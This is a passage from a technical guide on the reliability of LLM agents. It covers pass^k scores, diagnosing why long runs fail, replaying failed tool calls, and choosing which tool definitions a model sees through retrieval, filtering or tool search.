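| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 scores only nine points higher than Kimi-K3 on a single run, but it solves 2.7 times as many tasks every time in 20 attempts. That consistency may matter more to a business that handles the same kind of request every day.

These scores are still far higher than they would be if every run had the same independent chance of success. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.03% of them. The actual figure is 47.53% because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Lee found a similar split in Toolathlon, where 65.0% of model-task pairs failed in all three runs, 12.5% succeeded in all three, and 22.5% had mixed results. Raising an average success rate to the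 power *k* can therefore greatly underestimate pass^k, so builders should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

The result also depends on how many times the agent attempts each task. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in real software products, Kimi-K3 solved 58.82% of tasks in all three runs, well above its pass^20 in the business test. The tasks differ, but an unreliable agent also has fewer chances to fail in three runs than in 20. Even 20 successes in a row on one task don't prove near-perfect reliability, since an agent with an 86% chance of success per run would achieve that about 5% of the time.

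## Finding out which cause spoiled a run

When a long run fails, its prompt is usually long, contains text the task doesn't need and includes some of the agent's own mistakes. The agent has also taken many steps, each with some chance of error. Researchers disagree about which of these causes does the most harm. A builder needs to know which one to fix, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, deleting old text shortens the prompt but may remove something the agent needs.

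### Four explanations for the same decline

Du and colleagues blame the length of the prompt. The NoisyBench results point to distracting content, and the planted-error experiment by Sinha and colleagues points to the agent's own mistakes. The fourth explanation is the number of dependent steps.

All four causes would make longer runs fail more often, so that pattern alone can't show which one spoiled a run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and classified the decline in long tasks under context accumulation. One study it cites found that web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks inside a longer interaction history. The agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. The length of the history could have caused this, but so could its irrelevant content or the agents' own failed attempts.

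### Mittal's comparison of steps and length

Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of prompt length in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study of 10,664 runs across nine models. Six of the models are open, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three are commercial.

In three of the four tasks, the model follows a series of instructions. It updates several account balances, tracks one variable among distractors, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, it has to reach the end of a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals one link at a time. Only the fourth task is a real tool-use loop, and the table shows the percentage of its runs that succeeded.

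| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 93 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |

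Mittal compared three formulas for the decline on all four tasks. The geometric one, *p*ᵗ, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

To find the cause, Mittal ran the three instruction-following tasks in three versions with the same operations, using 2 to 32 steps. The measure is the slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success, ln(success/failure), each time the number of steps doubles. The last column illustrates each slope for a model that succeeds 80% of the time at two steps.

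| Version | What the model receives | Change per doubling | Success at 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 41% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent turns | −0.69 | 20% |
| Padded | All the instructions in one turn | −0.40 | 45% |

The compressed version declined faster than the natural one, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 3 × 10⁻⁶). If long prompts caused the decline, it should have declined more slowly. The single-turn version started lower but declined at about the same rate as the natural one, so splitting the work into turns doesn't seem to be the cause either. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, and warns builders against truncating the history to save money.

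### What the comparison leaves open

The warning about truncation is better supported than the conclusion about length. No version kept the steps the same and added irrelevant text, and the one called "padded" contains no such text. Even 32 short instructions make a short prompt by current standards, so length was unlikely to do much harm. The study therefore can't rule out the losses other researchers measured at 30,000 tokens or more.

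The compressed version may also have removed information that the model needed. Mittal's own explanation is that the model lost its earlier reasoning. *T1* (2026) reports a more extreme version of this problem in a training project for coding agents. A wrong setting made 98.3% of full-summary attempts fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated finished work, which lengthened the average run from 22 turns to 30.

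Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result to Mittal. When they kept only the most recent turns of the running-sum task, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows worked better. Each new total depends only on the previous total and the next word, so the deleted turns contained the model's old mistakes but nothing it still needed. The two findings are compatible if shortening the history helps when it removes errors and hurts when it removes information the model still needs.

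The data have other weaknesses. The models were all small or from earlier generations. The success rates in the tool-use table match multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell. An agent with an 18% chance of success would still have a 5% chance of failing all 15. According to the abstract, every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero, but two of the nine did badly even at two steps, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at four. Mittal also ran out of API budget before testing 32 steps in this task, and the comparison of the three versions doesn't include the task.

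The number of steps alone doesn't explain the results. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. If its step accuracy had stayed constant, it would have succeeded in 76% of 16-step runs, but it succeeded in only 13%. Across all the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Something made the later steps harder, and the agent's own errors are an obvious possible cause. In 21% of runs, the model also produced at least one turn that the harness couldn't parse as an action, which a better output format might fix.

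Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks also need careful reading. From a mean step accuracy of 0.61, Mittal projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 36% at 15, 33% at 20, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. These figures can't come from applying the geometric formula to the mean, because 0.61⁸ is only about 0.02. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation, but the figures would make sense if each combination of model and task was projected separately and the results were then averaged. For example, if 24% of combinations never fail, 27% get 95% of steps right and 49% get 23% right, the mean step accuracy is 0.61 and the averages match all five projections to within about one percentage point. On this reading, the 24% at 100 steps is roughly the share of combinations in which the task was trivial for the model, so it is a poor guide to any particular agent's chances.

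### How search runs end

How a run ends gives some evidence about what spoiled it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching web pages or a fixed collection of documents. They tested four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, classified each run's ending from the answer and the reasoning just before it. It agreed with human labels on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs.

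The table shows the percentage of runs with each ending on a 100-question sample of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark.

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Unsure and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |

None of these runs filled the context window or reached the turn limit. GLM-4.7 made an average of only 28 tool calls, yet 58.2% of its runs ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had described as doubtful in its reasoning. These endings were also common when the model failed a question that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts, so the agent had often stopped too early on a question it could solve.

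The pattern depends on the task. On another search benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, all four models gave confident wrong answers more often than they gave up or gave uncertain answers.

Xia and colleagues also had a model label each step according to whether the agent was struggling, meaning it kept failing or made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively, as were longer runs among those with a similar share. Both length and struggling therefore seem to matter, but the researchers didn't deliberately vary either one. Question difficulty could explain some of the pattern, because a hard question produces more failed searches and a longer run and is also more likely to go unanswered.

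They then told agents to continue after an inconclusive ending, up to twice per run. This barely lowered the rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp, from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. Methods that shortened the history reduced the rate much more, which suggests that the accumulated history was part of the problem, not just the agents' tendency to stop early.

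A builder can sort failed runs in the same way before trying anything that takes more effort. If most of them end in confident wrong answers, an instruction to keep searching addresses the wrong problem. The method requires readable reasoning, so Xia and colleagues left out closed models, whose providers usually encrypt it.

### Added text and a written counter

An experiment from October 2026 shows why a single score for each step can hide what spoiled a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate. The model's own answers stayed in the history, and Serval scored each part separately.

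The counter was never wrong in 20 runs with no added text, which totaled 8,000 steps. A long chain of dependent steps can therefore succeed if each step is easy enough. But errors in spotting duplicates were about nine times as frequent after step 200 as before it. The model sometimes missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and sometimes reported new codes as old.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The harness didn't keep the blocks in the history, so at step 100 they made the prompt only 14% longer. Yet the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying codes and adding numbers didn't clearly change. Text that helps with one part of a task can also harm another, since a list of the codes already seen reduced errors in spotting duplicates but made the counter go wrong in all 20 runs.

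Serval also planted an error by adding 10 to one of the model's counters around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. When each later message began with the last correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps.

A final experiment combined the irrelevant block with this reminder in runs of 200 steps.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Answers with a wrong counter |
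|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and the exact reminder | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The neutral text shows that the extra length didn't produce the benefit. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again.

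These results come from one small model and a trivial counter, and Serval doesn't claim that they apply to harder arithmetic. The reminder also came from a program that always had the true count. An invoice agent's harness could count processed invoices, but it often won't have the right value for state that is less mechanical to track.

### Before replaying a failed run

To find the cause of a particular failure, a builder can rerun the agent from just before the error with one thing in the prompt changed.

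Diagnosing a failed run includes checking whether the agent failed at all. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system and found that a provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels supplied with the data attributed the failure to an agent other than the crashed one in 21 cases. A sudden drop in prompt length is another warning sign.

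The other check is to find where the error began. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs and found that in the question-answering runs, which made up most of the sample, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of all the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. No human checked the annotations, so the percentages are rough. A builder should still trace a wrong value back to its first appearance, because a replay that starts later only tests whether the agent notices the mistake.

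Another model's guess about which step spoiled a run can be a useful hypothesis to test, but it is not a substitute for a replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on one benchmark for this task is about 14%.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested such suggestions in a simulated back office. They restored the state before the chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. They also replayed the original action five times as a placebo and subtracted its success rate, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, proposed actions that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. When one strong model was required to change the last step, its result fell by 17.1 points, which is further evidence that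 the last step is often too late to intervene.

A replay needs the agent's environment as well as its prompt. If the original run changed a database, the builder has to restore it. An email tool must write to a test mailbox. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save matching checkpoints of the prompt and the environment for this purpose. Canale and Soulis replay every earlier action and check that each tool result is identical before they change anything. The replay must also include the model's earlier reasoning, as in the MD5 experiment.

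### Replaying one failed call

Suppose the invoice agent has to send reminders for 20 unpaid invoices. For the eighteenth, invoice 2041, the customer has already paid €300 of the €1,200, so the reminder should ask for €900, but the agent asks for €1,200.

The prompt for this call has 90,000 tokens. It contains the invoice and the payment record, so the agent had all the information it needed. It also contains two earlier reminders in which the agent ignored a part-payment, and a 30,000-token search result full of paid invoices. One of those invoices is for €1,200 and belongs to a customer with nearly the same name.

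The builder restores the state from before the faulty call and has the model make that call 25 times with each of five prompts. The results here are invented.

| Prompt | What changes | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 3 of 25 |
| Errors corrected | The two earlier reminders ask for the right amounts | 5 of 25 |
| Irrelevant text removed | The list of paid invoices is gone | 20 of 25 |
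| Neutral padding | 30,000 tokens of tool results from another job replace the list | 18 of 25 |
| Fresh prompt | Only the instructions, tool definitions, request and records for invoice 2041 remain | 22 of 25 |

In this example, the list of paid invoices was the main cause of the problem. Removing the list improved the results, and replacing it with other text of the same length kept most of that improvement, so the list's content mattered more than its length. Correcting the earlier reminders made no clear difference.

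| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The original prompt usually succeeds | The failure was an occasional slip, which becomes likely over many steps |
| Correcting the errors restores success | The agent's own mistakes misled it |
| Removing text helps, and padding keeps the gain | The content of the text did the harm |
| Removing text helps, but padding cancels the gain | The length of the prompt did the harm |
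| Only the fresh prompt helps | Several causes combined, or the harmful text is still in the other versions |
| Even the fresh prompt fails | The step is too hard, the instructions or tool definitions are unclear, or the needed state is incomplete |

Each edit must keep the rest of the history consistent. If the builder corrects a customer number, the tool results that followed from the wrong number have to change too. The padding needs the same checks as the filler in a length test. If only the fresh prompt helps, the next test is to make two changes at once, such as correcting the errors and removing the list.

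Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used a similar length control on conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it rewrite the final answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores in 264 conversations rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length. The content of the old replies was therefore the problem, although conversations this short are weak evidence about prompts of 90,000 tokens.

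Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements may be chance, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each with the original score, without a placebo replay. Once the broader replays have shown that the history did harm, a builder can use this method to narrow down which part was responsible.

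To estimate how much the number of steps contributed to the failures, which a replay of one call can't show, the builder can test every step from a fresh prompt and multiply the success rates. If each of 60 steps succeeds 98% of the time, the agent should complete about 30% of its runs, assuming it repairs no errors. A real success rate near 30% would mean that the number of steps is enough to explain the failures, while a rate of 5% would mean that the growing history makes the steps harder.

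### How many repeats a replay needs

The number of replays needed depends on the size of the improvement. The table shows how many replays of each prompt give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the original prompt succeeds 10% of the time.

| Success after the change | Replays of each prompt |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 10 |
| 50% | about 25 |
| 30% | about 70 |
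| 20% | more than 200 |

Comparing four changed prompts with the original creates four chances of a false result, and correcting for this takes about 40% more replays. Canale and Soulis used five replays, which is enough to estimate an average over 62 failures but too few to draw a conclusion about a single failure.

Showing that two prompts work equally well takes more replays than showing that one is better. In the invented example, the difference between 20 and 18 correct calls is compatible with length lowering the agent's rate of correct calls by as much as 32 percentage points. The builder could say that the paid invoices did harm, but could not rule out that length did too.

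With caching at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, making the same call 25 times with a 90,000-token prompt costs about $0.90 plus output. Letting the agent continue to the end each time costs far more, and new errors along the way can obscure the effect of the change. Full runs are necessary only when the damage appears several steps after the change.

Whole runs vary a lot even when nothing changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a new configuration seemed to raise the score by 0.300. After repeated runs, both configurations scored 0.800. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a model upgrade on one coding task took about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart took 39 to 113.

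*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives figures of about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These look lower because each run covers a whole benchmark, which partly averages out the luck on individual tasks. They apply when a builder has fixed a likely cause and wants to know whether the agent has improved overall.

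## Choosing which tool definitions the model sees

Trimming the tool definitions shortens every prompt in a run. The risk is that the builder hides a tool the agent needs.

### What a large catalogue costs

PayPal connects its agents to more than 2,000 internal tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that the definitions took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, before the user typed anything. If that figure covers all 2,000 tools, each definition averaged about 70 tokens. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* estimates that 50 tools take 10,000–20,000 tokens, or 200–400 each. At that rate, PayPal's tool definitions wouldn't fit in the window.

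A much smaller setup can also take up a lot of context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* page estimates that the tool definitions for five common MCP servers, including GitHub and Slack, use about 55,000 tokens.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens tool definitions add over a task. The benchmark has 47 tasks in simulated apps, such as chat, shopping and flights, with 315 tools whose definitions take about 30,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash made about 11 tool calls per task, so it read the definitions 12 times, for a total of 360,000 tokens. On average, it wrote 901 tokens per task and received 1,750 in tool results. When tools return short answers, the definitions can make up nearly all of what the model reads.

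### Whether extra tools cause mistakes

Li and colleagues tested whether irrelevant tools also lower accuracy by giving four models the tools each ComplexMCP task needed, then adding others until the model had the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed markedly fewer tasks when given more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. Anthropic still warns that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30–50 tools, but gives no data for that range.

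The kind of tool probably matters as much as the number. An agent that has to send an email is unlikely to call a currency converter by mistake, but it might call the wrong email tool if there are two. Two simulations by the same researchers include several kinds of tools that an agent might wrongly choose.

| Kind of tool | Example from the simulations | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
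| Near-duplicate | `search_email_ids` next to `search_emails` | `find_invoice_ids` next to `find_invoices` |
| Wrong effect | `create_event` when the user wants to move an event | `create_invoice` when the user wants a reminder |
| Premature | `update_event` before the agent has the event's ID | `send_email` before the agent has the address |
| Risky | `delete_email` | `delete_invoice` |

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, with 100 tools that returned scripted results. With every tool visible, the models completed 83% of the tasks on average, ranging from 48% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. They called a wrong tool 1.25 times per task, but took a premature action, such as sending or updating something, only 0.03 times per task.

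*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested seven models with catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools. Average success was 32.1% when every tool was visible. Babu and Iyer also tested each kind of distractor separately, but their comparison lists only the best filtering method for each kind, so it doesn't show which kind most harms an agent that sees every tool.

The gap between 83% and 32.1% in two such similar designs suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of the simulation. Some of the failures can't be due to a confusing choice of tools, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2% of the ToolMenuBench tasks even when a filter left about one tool visible at each step. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of them with the same filter.

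### What makes a model pick one tool over another

In the study of MCP metadata that found a bias against the field name `recipient_id`, Li and colleagues also compared how different parts of a tool definition affect a model's choice. They gave five models sets of tools that could all do the job and differed in only one part of the definition. They varied the order of the tools and estimated how much each difference changed the log-odds that a model would pick a tool.

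The parameter schema mattered most. With three tools to choose from, the median effect of a schema change was to multiply the odds of selection by about 46 (3.82 in log-odds), compared with about 4 (1.48) for server names. Models generally selected tools with separate fields, such as `owner` and `repo`, over tools with one combined field. Explaining the parameters in the description clearly raised selection in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly lowered it in none, while the tool's name made a clear difference in only 6 of 29. When two order-placing tools differed only in the name of the tool or its server, the models picked whichever came first in 92–100% of trials.

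The choice mattered in one test, where the user wanted a copy of an email sent to someone else and only one of the two tools could do this, because it had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when its recipient field had the poor name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of trials.

Giving both email tools the same parameter descriptions removed the bias against `recipient_id`. A builder who has to keep two similar tools can therefore start by describing their parameters, and should test the tools listed in both orders. These tests covered only single tool choices and didn't run the tools.

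### A hand-picked set

The simplest way to shorten the list is to choose the tools by hand. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) counted the tokens for a simulated catalogue of 120 tools. Keeping 30 of them cut the definitions by 75%, from 47,312 tokens to 11,865.

They also project success rates of about 58% for the hand-picked set and 72% for the full catalogue, using published data on how models perform with long prompts and how well tool retrieval works. They didn't run any agents. The projections illustrate a real danger: the person choosing the tools may omit one that an unusual task needs, and the agent then has no way to get it.

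A fixed set of tools suits an agent with a narrow job, such as the invoice agent with its three tools. Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calling, with every definition in the prompt, when there are fewer than 10 tools or every request uses all of them.

### Retrieval by similarity

A program can also choose the tools for each request. It converts the request and every tool definition into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and shows the model the *k* tools whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

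Li and colleagues compared this with the full list in ComplexMCP. The table also includes a search tool that the model can call during the task. The token counts are for Gemini 3 Flash's first prompt, and the other columns show the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Tools in the first prompt | Tokens | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29,964 | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| The 60 most similar | 6,795 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
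| The 30 most similar | 3,544 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| Only a search tool | 334 | 36.9 | 25.5 |

These results come from real model runs, three per task. With only 47 tasks, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the fall from 55.3% to 13.5% is far too large for that. The tasks were feasible, since three human volunteers with the same tools completed 93.6% of them.

The fall probably occurs mainly because a necessary tool may not resemble the request. In the simulated chat app, sending a message may require the agent to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact. The user mentions none of these steps. Similarly, a request to send a reminder about an unpaid invoice resembles `find_invoices` and `send_email`, but not `get_customer`. With only 30 tools, Gemini 3 Flash made 6.5 calls per task that failed when they ran, compared with 0.7 with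 the full list. Many such failures in a log may therefore mean that a tool is missing.

The retriever used a small embedding model and searched only once, with the user's original request. A better retriever might close some of the gap.

### Weighing saved tokens against missing tools

Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested similarity retrieval on 140 requests and 121 tools. The three most similar tools included at least one needed tool for 97.1% of requests. But the paper's figures imply that a request needed about 2.9 tools on average, and the top three included only 59.6% of all the needed tools. That share rose to 72.5% with five tools and 90.6% with ten.

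Suppose the invoice agent's three tools are part of a catalogue of this size, with 300 tokens per definition. The harness retrieves tools once, at the start, and the task takes four model calls. If each needed tool appears independently with probability *r*, all three appear with probability *r*³. The costs use the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier. The column with caching assumes that the full list is already in the cache from earlier runs, but that the harness has to write each retrieved set to the cache afresh.

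| Tools shown | Definition tokens over four calls | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Chance that all three needed tools appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 145,200 | 58.1¢ | 2.9¢ | 100% |
| 10 | 12,000 | 4.8¢ | 1.7¢ | 74% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 2.4¢ | 0.8¢ | 38% |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1.4¢ | 0.5¢ | 21% |

Showing the model ten tools instead of three adds 8,400 tokens but makes it more than three times as likely to have every tool it needs. Compared with showing the full list, showing ten tools saves 53 cents per run without caching, but about a quarter of runs lack a needed tool. If all of those runs fail, retrieval loses money once a failure costs more than about $2. With caching, retrieval saves only 1.2 cents per run and loses money once a failure costs more than about 5 cents. A large cached catalogue can therefore be cheaper than retrieval, as long as it fits in the context window and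 doesn't confuse the model.

Retrieving tools before each step would make the agent more likely to find all the tools it needs. If each of three searches had a 97.1% chance of finding the right tool, the agent would get all three in 92% of runs. This estimate is optimistic because the 97.1% counts a search as successful if it finds any one of several needed tools.

Some of Mudunuri and colleagues' figures appear inconsistent. They report the same 99.6% token saving whether they retrieve one tool or ten, although retrieving ten of 121 similar-sized definitions would save only about 92%. They also report a precision of 92.1% and a hit rate of 85.0% for a single retrieved tool, although the two should be equal in that case.

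### Filtering by what the agent already knows

The next approach chooses tools based on the state of the task. Each tool has a contract that lists the information it needs and produces. The harness shows the model only the tools whose inputs the agent already has. At the start of the invoice task, it would hide `get_customer` because the agent has no customer number yet.

Babu and Iyer compared this filter with others in both simulations. The keyword filters rank tools by how many words they share with the task. The two filters in the last rows also take the goal as input and compute a route to it from the contracts. One shows the model every tool on the route, and the other shows only the next tool.

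| Tools shown | ToolChoiceConfusion, success | ToolChoiceConfusion, tokens per task | ToolMenuBench, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 24,569 | 32.1% |
| Top five by keyword | 61% | 4,407 | 22.1% |
| Top ten by keyword | 72% | 5,039 | 22.4% |
| Inputs available | 65% | 4,354 | 24.0% |
| Whole route | 99% | 2,555 | 24.0% |
| Next tool only | 99% | 2,405 | 85.7% |

In ToolChoiceConfusion, showing the model only the tools whose inputs were available cut token use by 82%, but success fell by 18 points. The right next tool should still have been visible, because its inputs were available. The filter probably lowered success because it kept tools that could run but didn't help, and hid later tools that would have given the model a reason to take the right step. For example, if a user asks to move an appointment and `update_event` is hidden, `create_event` may look like the best choice.

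Showing only the next tool did best in both simulations, but it comes close to giving the model the answer. The filter receives the goal and handwritten contracts and finds the shortest route to the goal, so the model only has to fill in the arguments. Few real agents have this much information. An incorrect contract could hide the right tool, and when the filter finds no route, it shows no tools.

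The whole-route filter scored 99% in the ToolChoiceConfusion simulation, where it left about two tools visible per step. It scored 24.0% in the ToolMenuBench simulation, where it left 26, almost the same number as the simpler filter. Because it barely narrowed the choice in ToolMenuBench, its low score there is weak evidence about whether whole-route filtering works.

### A search tool the model calls itself

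The harness can give the model a tool for searching the catalogue instead of guessing in advance what the agent will need. In ComplexMCP, this worked better than retrieving tools once at the start, but both models still did worse than with the full list. In Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, replacing the full list with a search tool raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. One possible reason for the difference is that ComplexMCP's tools depend heavily on one another, so a model that can't see the whole catalogue may not know what to search for.

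PayPal's version replaces the catalogue with two tools, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. The first returns five definitions by default, and the second runs the chosen tool. Saha and colleagues report that this cut the definitions from 140,200 tokens to about 1,300 in production. If the search index is missing, the system goes back to listing every tool, so an outage can fill most of the context window. These token counts don't measure whether agents find the right tools.

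*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work when they can find tools only by searching. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and every task needs at least five different tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 51.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about ten searches for every tool call but scored only 52.2%. Across ten models, accuracy correlated (0.80) with the share of searches that described the result the agent wanted rather than the data it already had.

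Liu and colleagues studied failed runs and found that, for 78.0% of the calls that brought the agent no closer to an answer, the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. About three quarters of the unhelpful calls used tools from recent searches, although the useful tool had often appeared much earlier. Builders can log every search result to check whether the right tool appeared. If it never did, the search or the tool definitions need improving. If it appeared but the model didn't use it, a better retriever won't help much.

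Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the necessary tools with broken or misleading ones, but always left at least one route to completing the task. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4% when only the longest route remained. Tools that silently returned useless values did more harm than tools that returned an error. Telling agents to continue after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than 5 points.

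### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now offer tool search through their APIs. With Anthropic's, the developer sends every definition but marks some for deferred loading. Claude's context initially contains only the search tool and the unmarked tools. Claude can search with a text pattern or ordinary words, and the API adds matching definitions to the conversation, by default up to five. These definitions stay in the history, so Claude can use them again without another search.

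Anthropic says this typically saves more than 85% of the definition tokens. It suggests using search once there are at least 10 tools or the definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, and keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. Anthropic's agent toolkit has a setting that turns search on only when the definitions exceed a chosen share of the context window, such as 5%.

The search covers the names and descriptions of both tools and arguments, so a description should include words that users use. Anthropic also recommends giving related tools a common prefix and listing the available categories in the system prompt. The list may help with the problem seen in ComplexMCP, because the model then knows what kinds of tools exist before it searches. A search with no matches returns an empty list rather than an error, so a harness that logs only errors won't record these searches.

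In OpenAI's Responses API, tool search requires GPT-5.4 or later. OpenAI recommends grouping functions into namespaces or MCP servers because its models have mainly learned to search those. An OpenAI example for GPT-6 Astra puts customer-record functions in a `crm` namespace and defers loading `list_open_orders` until the model needs it.

### Names first, full schemas on demand

A harness can also keep a short description of every tool in the prompt and load a tool's full schema only when the model selects it. The context then lists every available tool, which a search tool alone can't guarantee.

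Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025), in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model trained to work this way on a phone. Together with more compact schemas, it made the initial tool text more than six times shorter. They scored the choice of tools with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools. F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.86 on tasks with several tools, but fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on tasks that combined phone tools with a cloud agent. When they also replaced the history with compact notes, the scores were 0.93 and 0.94, so the drop can be avoided. Typically, the method fails when the model chooses the wrong tool from its short description and never sees the schema of the right one.

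Sadani and Kumar's Tool Attention combines short tool descriptions with similarity retrieval. They report that it cuts tokens from 47,300 to 2,400, or 95%, but the short descriptions alone take about 4,800 tokens, so the lower figure apparently leaves them out. Including them brings the total to about 7,200 and the saving to 85%. The rise in success from 72% to 94% is projected, like the figures for the hand-picked set, and they did not test an agent. The way the harness handles calls to tools whose full schemas aren't loaded is still worth copying. It rejects the call and lists the available tools, which prevents the model from guessing at the parameters.

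### Changing the list during a run

A filter that picks new tools at every step can cost more than it saves, because each change to the definitions invalidates the cache. In the earlier 50-turn example, the input cost $1.74 with caching. If a filter cut the fixed part of the prompt from 20,000 tokens to 5,000 but changed the definitions at every turn, the total input would shrink by 750,000 tokens but cost $15.70, because all the remaining tokens would be billed at the full price.

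Deferred loading preserves the cache, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* page. PayPal's two tools also preserve it, because the definitions arrive as ordinary search results. A builder without either option can choose the tools before the first call and keep the list fixed until the run ends.

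## Deciding what a tool call returns

Many tools return whatever the underlying system produces, but a builder can decide which fields the model gets, in what format, and how many records at a time. Shortening a result before it enters the prompt also avoids the cache break that deleting text later would cause.

### Choosing the fields

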